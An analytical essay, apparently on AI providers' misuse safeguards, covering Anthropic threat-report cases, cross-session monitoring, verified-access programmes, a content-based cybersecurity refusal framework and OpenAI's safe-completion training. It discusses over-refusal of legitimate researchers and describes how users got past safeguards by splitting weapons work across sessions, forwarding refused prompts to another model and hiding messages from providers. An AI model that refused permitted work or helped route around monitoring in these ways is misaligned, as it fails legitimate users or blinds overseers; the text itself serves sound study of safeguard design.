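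Keeping a toxin's identity out of a progress report is more suspicious, because regional restrictions are no reason to do that. But a scientist might do it to protect unpublished results or follow secrecy rules. The platform in the chikungunya case sent another company's model the prompts that Claude would refuse, and its developers described this as a way to reduce over-refusal. A legitimate virologist who kept getting refusals would want the same feature.

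Anthropic banned the accounts. In the venom and toxin cases, it cited violations of its regional rules, which it could establish without knowing what the scientists intended. In the chikungunya case, the platform's operator regained access within days.

Harm classifiers had mixed success in these cases. They blocked the chikungunya grant application and confined the bird flu work to Anthropic's weakest models. But they let a customer use Claude Opus 5 to draft the complete orthopoxvirus application in about an hour, because the application explicitly focused on weakening the virus. They also mostly didn't block the venom and toxin work, because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons.

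The report also cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. If one of them had truthfully explained the purpose of a request as they understood it, a perfect judge of intent would have rated it harmless, even though the results were meant for weapons. A user's intent is therefore not always enough to predict how someone else will use the work.

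Outsiders can't check Anthropic's interpretation of the five cases because the company withheld the names of the institutions and countries. The cases show that a user's purpose can remain unclear after a long investigation. They can't be used to estimate how often account history leaves it unclear, because Anthropic chose them for being notable.

### Linking requests across sessions

The same threat report contains stronger evidence for looking at more than one conversation. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Each request looked ordinary, but together they served to get restricted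 goods around European trade controls.

A cross-session monitor might detect such patterns by combining an account's conversations. If the burglar from the earlier example mentions his neighbours' holiday in one chat and asks about window locks in another, the monitor would receive both messages. But if a family shares the account, a daughter might have mentioned the holiday and her father might have asked about the locks because he was locked out. The monitor would then combine two harmless messages from different people into one suspicious pattern.

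Anthropic's cases show how large this problem can get. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A monitor that treated them as one user would attribute one customer's virus research to all the others. In another case, a Russian group that developed software for attack drones had nine accounts, eight of which contained only ordinary freelance work. Anyone who linked all nine would have had to decide whether to treat that work as suspicious too.

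Anthropic found these connections through investigations and gives no false positive rate for linking sessions. Li and colleagues didn't measure one either. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* calls for checks across prompts but leaves their design to future work. A good test would split harmful and harmless projects across several sessions, mix in shared accounts, and count how many uninvolved people the monitor flags.

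### Access controls and what a credential proves

Wybitul proposes asking users for evidence that is hard to fake instead of inferring their purpose from behaviour. Experts would first divide sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk, then choose a form of verification for each. When the model produced an answer, a classifier would determine its category and the system would check whether the user had the matching permission. A user without permission would get a refusal that names the required verification. If the classifier was unsure, the system could allow the answer but keep a more detailed log and review the answer before the user received it.

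In the paper's biology example, anyone can get basic knowledge, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and information about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. An identity check would cost less than $2 per user. Wybitul also suggests a method, still theoretical, that stores restricted knowledge in separate parts of the model. When a question activated one of these parts, the system would check whether the user had permission and stop the model if they did not.

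If a company asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users lose nothing, because they can verify themselves or accept the refusal they would have received anyway. They are worse off if the company also requires verification for answers that are freely available today. Wybitul estimates that a badly calibrated system that required it for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. Most of the affected users would be biologists, though each would have to complete the check only once.

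A credential helps to the extent that it is harder for malicious people to get than for legitimate users. An identity check could deter someone who fears being traced, and a biosafety certificate could exclude a novice who wants to make a weapon at home. But a certificate that someone can handle dangerous material responsibly doesn't show what they will do with an answer. The orthopoxvirus application described access to high-containment facilities, so the scientists behind it might well have had the required certificates. Even with access controls, Anthropic would still have had to decide whether to trust their institution.

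### Trusted access at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI already runs a programme of this kind, Trusted Access for Cyber. Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its cybersecurity capabilities and the defensive work they want to do, and provide information to help verify their identity. OpenAI reviews each request before granting access, and considers the risk and the intended use as well as the applicant's identity.

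OpenAI expanded the programme in April 2026, adding new levels of identity verification, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Users with the highest level of approval can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which has fewer restrictions on tasks such as vulnerability research. According to Digital Today, this followed complaints from security partners that earlier models had refused legitimate questions. Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic routes higher-risk dual-use activities through it so that defenders can continue their work.

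These programmes assign permissions differently from Wybitul's proposal. Wybitul would give a verified virologist, who would still need separate permission for exploits, access to a category of answers about viruses. OpenAI approves a customer for a level of access, which can include a different model. A level is simpler to manage but may give a customer more access than its stated work requires. For example, a company that only needs to analyse malware might also get help finding new vulnerabilities.

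OpenAI also relies more on individual review. An applicant can invent a defensive purpose as easily as a user can in a prompt, but the application connects the claim to an identity. OpenAI can then compare later requests with the claim and withdraw access if they don't match. The system administrator could probably get approval if she worked for a bank with a security department, but she might have little evidence to support her application if she looked after a small charity's server as a volunteer.

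### Privacy, exclusion and stolen accounts

Verification links people's names to their questions. Wybitul warns of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and tools such as Clio. A leaked list of questions about poisons would embarrass a toxicologist even if the list were anonymous, and it would be much worse with her name and employer attached.

Account histories are also useful only if the company stores them. The platform in the chikungunya case hid its users' messages by using a zero-data-retention service, which doesn't keep prompts and answers. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology requires at least some stored data. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports that OpenAI may restrict some capabilities for customers whose data it can't see. But a hospital or a security company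 with confidential clients may have good reasons not to let a provider keep its data, and would then have to choose between confidentiality and the most capable tools.

Wybitul acknowledges that some certificates aren't available everywhere, and suggests manual approval until local authorities offer an equivalent. This could help people without a recognised employer, such as independent researchers, but it would be slow and depend on a reviewer's judgement. Exclusion can also make later evidence harder to interpret, because people who can't get access legitimately may turn to resellers and then look as if they had something to hide.

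Verification at registration doesn't prove who is using the account later. In a series of attacks by suspected members of the ShinyHunters group, a criminal used a stolen API key (a code that gives software access to a model) for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the key had belonged to a verified security company, the criminal might also have received that company's permissions. A provider can look for sudden changes in location or behaviour, but these can also occur when a legitimate company opens a new office or starts a new project.

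### Judging a cybersecurity request by its content

A company can avoid these problems by writing rules that don't depend on who the user is. *A Content-Based Framework* proposes this for cybersecurity. Experts rate a request on five dimensions and ignore any purpose the user states:

- Offensive action contribution is how much of an attack the model would carry out.
- Offensive risk is how much harm the attack could do, assuming that the user is an attacker.
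- Technical complexity is how much expertise the model's answer or action requires.
- Defensive benefit is how much the answer could improve security.
- Expected frequency for legitimate users is how often defenders make such requests.

An operator then decides which combinations to allow. In one example, a user submits a configuration file for DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The user asks for a version with protection against forged records and emails, or for a report on the trade-offs if the changes might slow the system down. The experts' ratings were:

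| Dimension | Rating |
|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | None or almost none |
| Offensive risk | Medium |
| Technical complexity | Practitioner, with about 3 to 10 years of experience |
| Defensive benefit | Significant |
| Expected frequency | Quite uncommon |

The paper applies three sample policies. The strictest refuses the request because it only allows requests with low offensive risk. The other two consider all five dimensions and allow it, since answering it would strengthen the system and contribute almost nothing to an attack. A scorer that gives each prompt a single number could also score this request low, but an operator couldn't tell whether that was because the possible attack was mild or because the answer wouldn't contribute to it.

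The dimensions can also separate requests that other systems classify alike. The paper compares two questions about making a program start automatically, one for a Windows computer and one for a Cisco network device. Three established classifications of attacks put both in the same category. The framework gives the Windows question a lower risk and a higher expected frequency, because many ordinary programs start this way.

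A rule that ignores the user's stated purpose makes decisions more consistent. In one test, three leading chatbots refused a request and then complied with another that asked for the same actions but had a different introduction. The rule also prevents attackers from gaining anything by inventing a defensive purpose. But it discards good evidence when a user admits to planning an attack, since few honest users would write that.

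The fifth dimension, how often legitimate users ask a question, partly reintroduces a judgement about intent. The paper treats a question that legitimate users rarely ask as a weak sign of malicious intent, but it is no evidence of intent if attackers ask it just as rarely. The paper proposes that future work also include the frequency among malicious users.

The framework is a way to write policies, not a working filter. Its examples rely on expert ratings, and someone would still have to build a classifier that assigns those ratings automatically. The experts sometimes disagreed about how much skill a task requires. No experiment compares the three policies on real traffic, so nobody knows how many defenders each would refuse. As with other prompt-level rules, an attacker can split a task into pieces that each contribute little.

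### Safe completions

OpenAI's safe-completion training changes the answer itself. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* starts with two questions that ask for the same information about igniting a pyrotechnic composition from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered one in detail and refused the other, which sounded more malicious. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, declined to give operational details for the question o3 had answered. It instead referred the user to safety standards and professional equipment, and offered other help.

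The method first teaches the model to choose between a full answer, a limited answer and a refusal with alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one grader then rates how safe the response is (s) and another how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

Suppose someone asks how car thieves work. The table shows the rewards for four possible answers, with invented ratings:

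| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview with some operational detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General overview of common methods | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Refusal without explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The model learns to prefer the general overview. It doesn't have to determine whether the user is a thief or a car owner, because the safety rating depends on how much the answer would help someone commit a crime. Unlike the cybersecurity framework, OpenAI's policy makes an exception if the user clearly states an intention to cause harm. The model should then refuse even if it would give the same general information to someone else.

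OpenAI compared safe completions with refusal training in a controlled experiment on two models that differed only in safety method. It also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, though these models differ in many other respects. The automated tests used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic on safety-related topics, with four answers to each.

In the controlled experiment, safe completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer and slightly more helpful. For prompts labelled malicious, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. OpenAI rated only safe answers for helpfulness and scored a useful alternative above a bare refusal, so this rise doesn't mean that the model helped more people commit crimes. Safety fell slightly for malicious prompts about illegal activities. From o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, the share of safe answers rose by 9 percentage points for dual-use prompts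 and 10 points for malicious ones.

Human reviewers also compared answers to 2,000 prompts. They saw neither OpenAI's safety policy nor the names of the models:

| Model | Answers rated safe | Share of comparisons in which it was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

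The remaining comparisons were ties on helpfulness. These results are good evidence that reviewers found the new answers more useful but not more dangerous. But the reviewers, like the automated graders, judged the text without knowing who had sent the prompts.

The mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers, so the number of serious mistakes fell by more than these percentages suggest. The controlled experiment found no loss of safety on these prompts and a gain of about half a point in helpfulness, so at least the helpfulness gain probably comes from the training method.

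### One question from four accounts

A partial answer works well if legitimate users can do without the dangerous detail, as the car owner can. The administrator's question is harder, because she and the intruder need the same command.

Suppose both of them can use either an ordinary account or one the provider has verified for security work. The intruder gets access to the verified account by stealing a key.

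| Rule | Administrator, verified | Administrator, ordinary | Intruder, ordinary | Intruder, stolen verified key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls for this kind of command | Command | Request to verify | Request to verify | Command |
| Content-based policy that allows the request | Command | Command | Command | Command |
| Content-based policy that refuses it | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
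| Safe completion without the command | General advice | General advice | General advice | General advice |

Of these rules, only access controls can give the administrator the command and withhold it from the intruder. They fail if the administrator can't verify her identity or the intruder has stolen a key. The other rules give both users the same answer, so they succeed only if that answer does more good than harm, as in the earlier rule for when to refuse.

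The server question probably contributes little to an attack and has a low offensive risk, since the command is easy to find elsewhere. Both of the more permissive sample policies in *A Content-Based Framework* would allow it, given its low risk and moderate defensive benefit. It is unclear whether the strictest policy would, because the paper describes that policy as allowing requests with low risk and moderate benefit, but one of its tables lists such a request as refused. Answering everyone seems sensible here, even though some answers will go to intruders.

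An operator could then reserve verification for requests with more serious consequences. If a user asked an agent to find weaknesses in a network, write exploits and run them, the model would carry out most of an attack, so the operator would have good reason to ask whether the user has permission to test that network. *A Content-Based Framework* suggests combining its policies with levels of verification in this way. Anthropic similarly recommends filters for the most dangerous biological content and trusted access for beneficial uses of it.

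This combination would help a legitimate security tester far more than it would help Anthropic decide the chikungunya case. A virologist in that case might pass an identity check, prove an affiliation and truthfully describe an interest in vaccines, while a military institute decides how to use the results. To assess that risk, a provider would need information about the institute, for example from a government or an independent inspection, and many providers could not get it.
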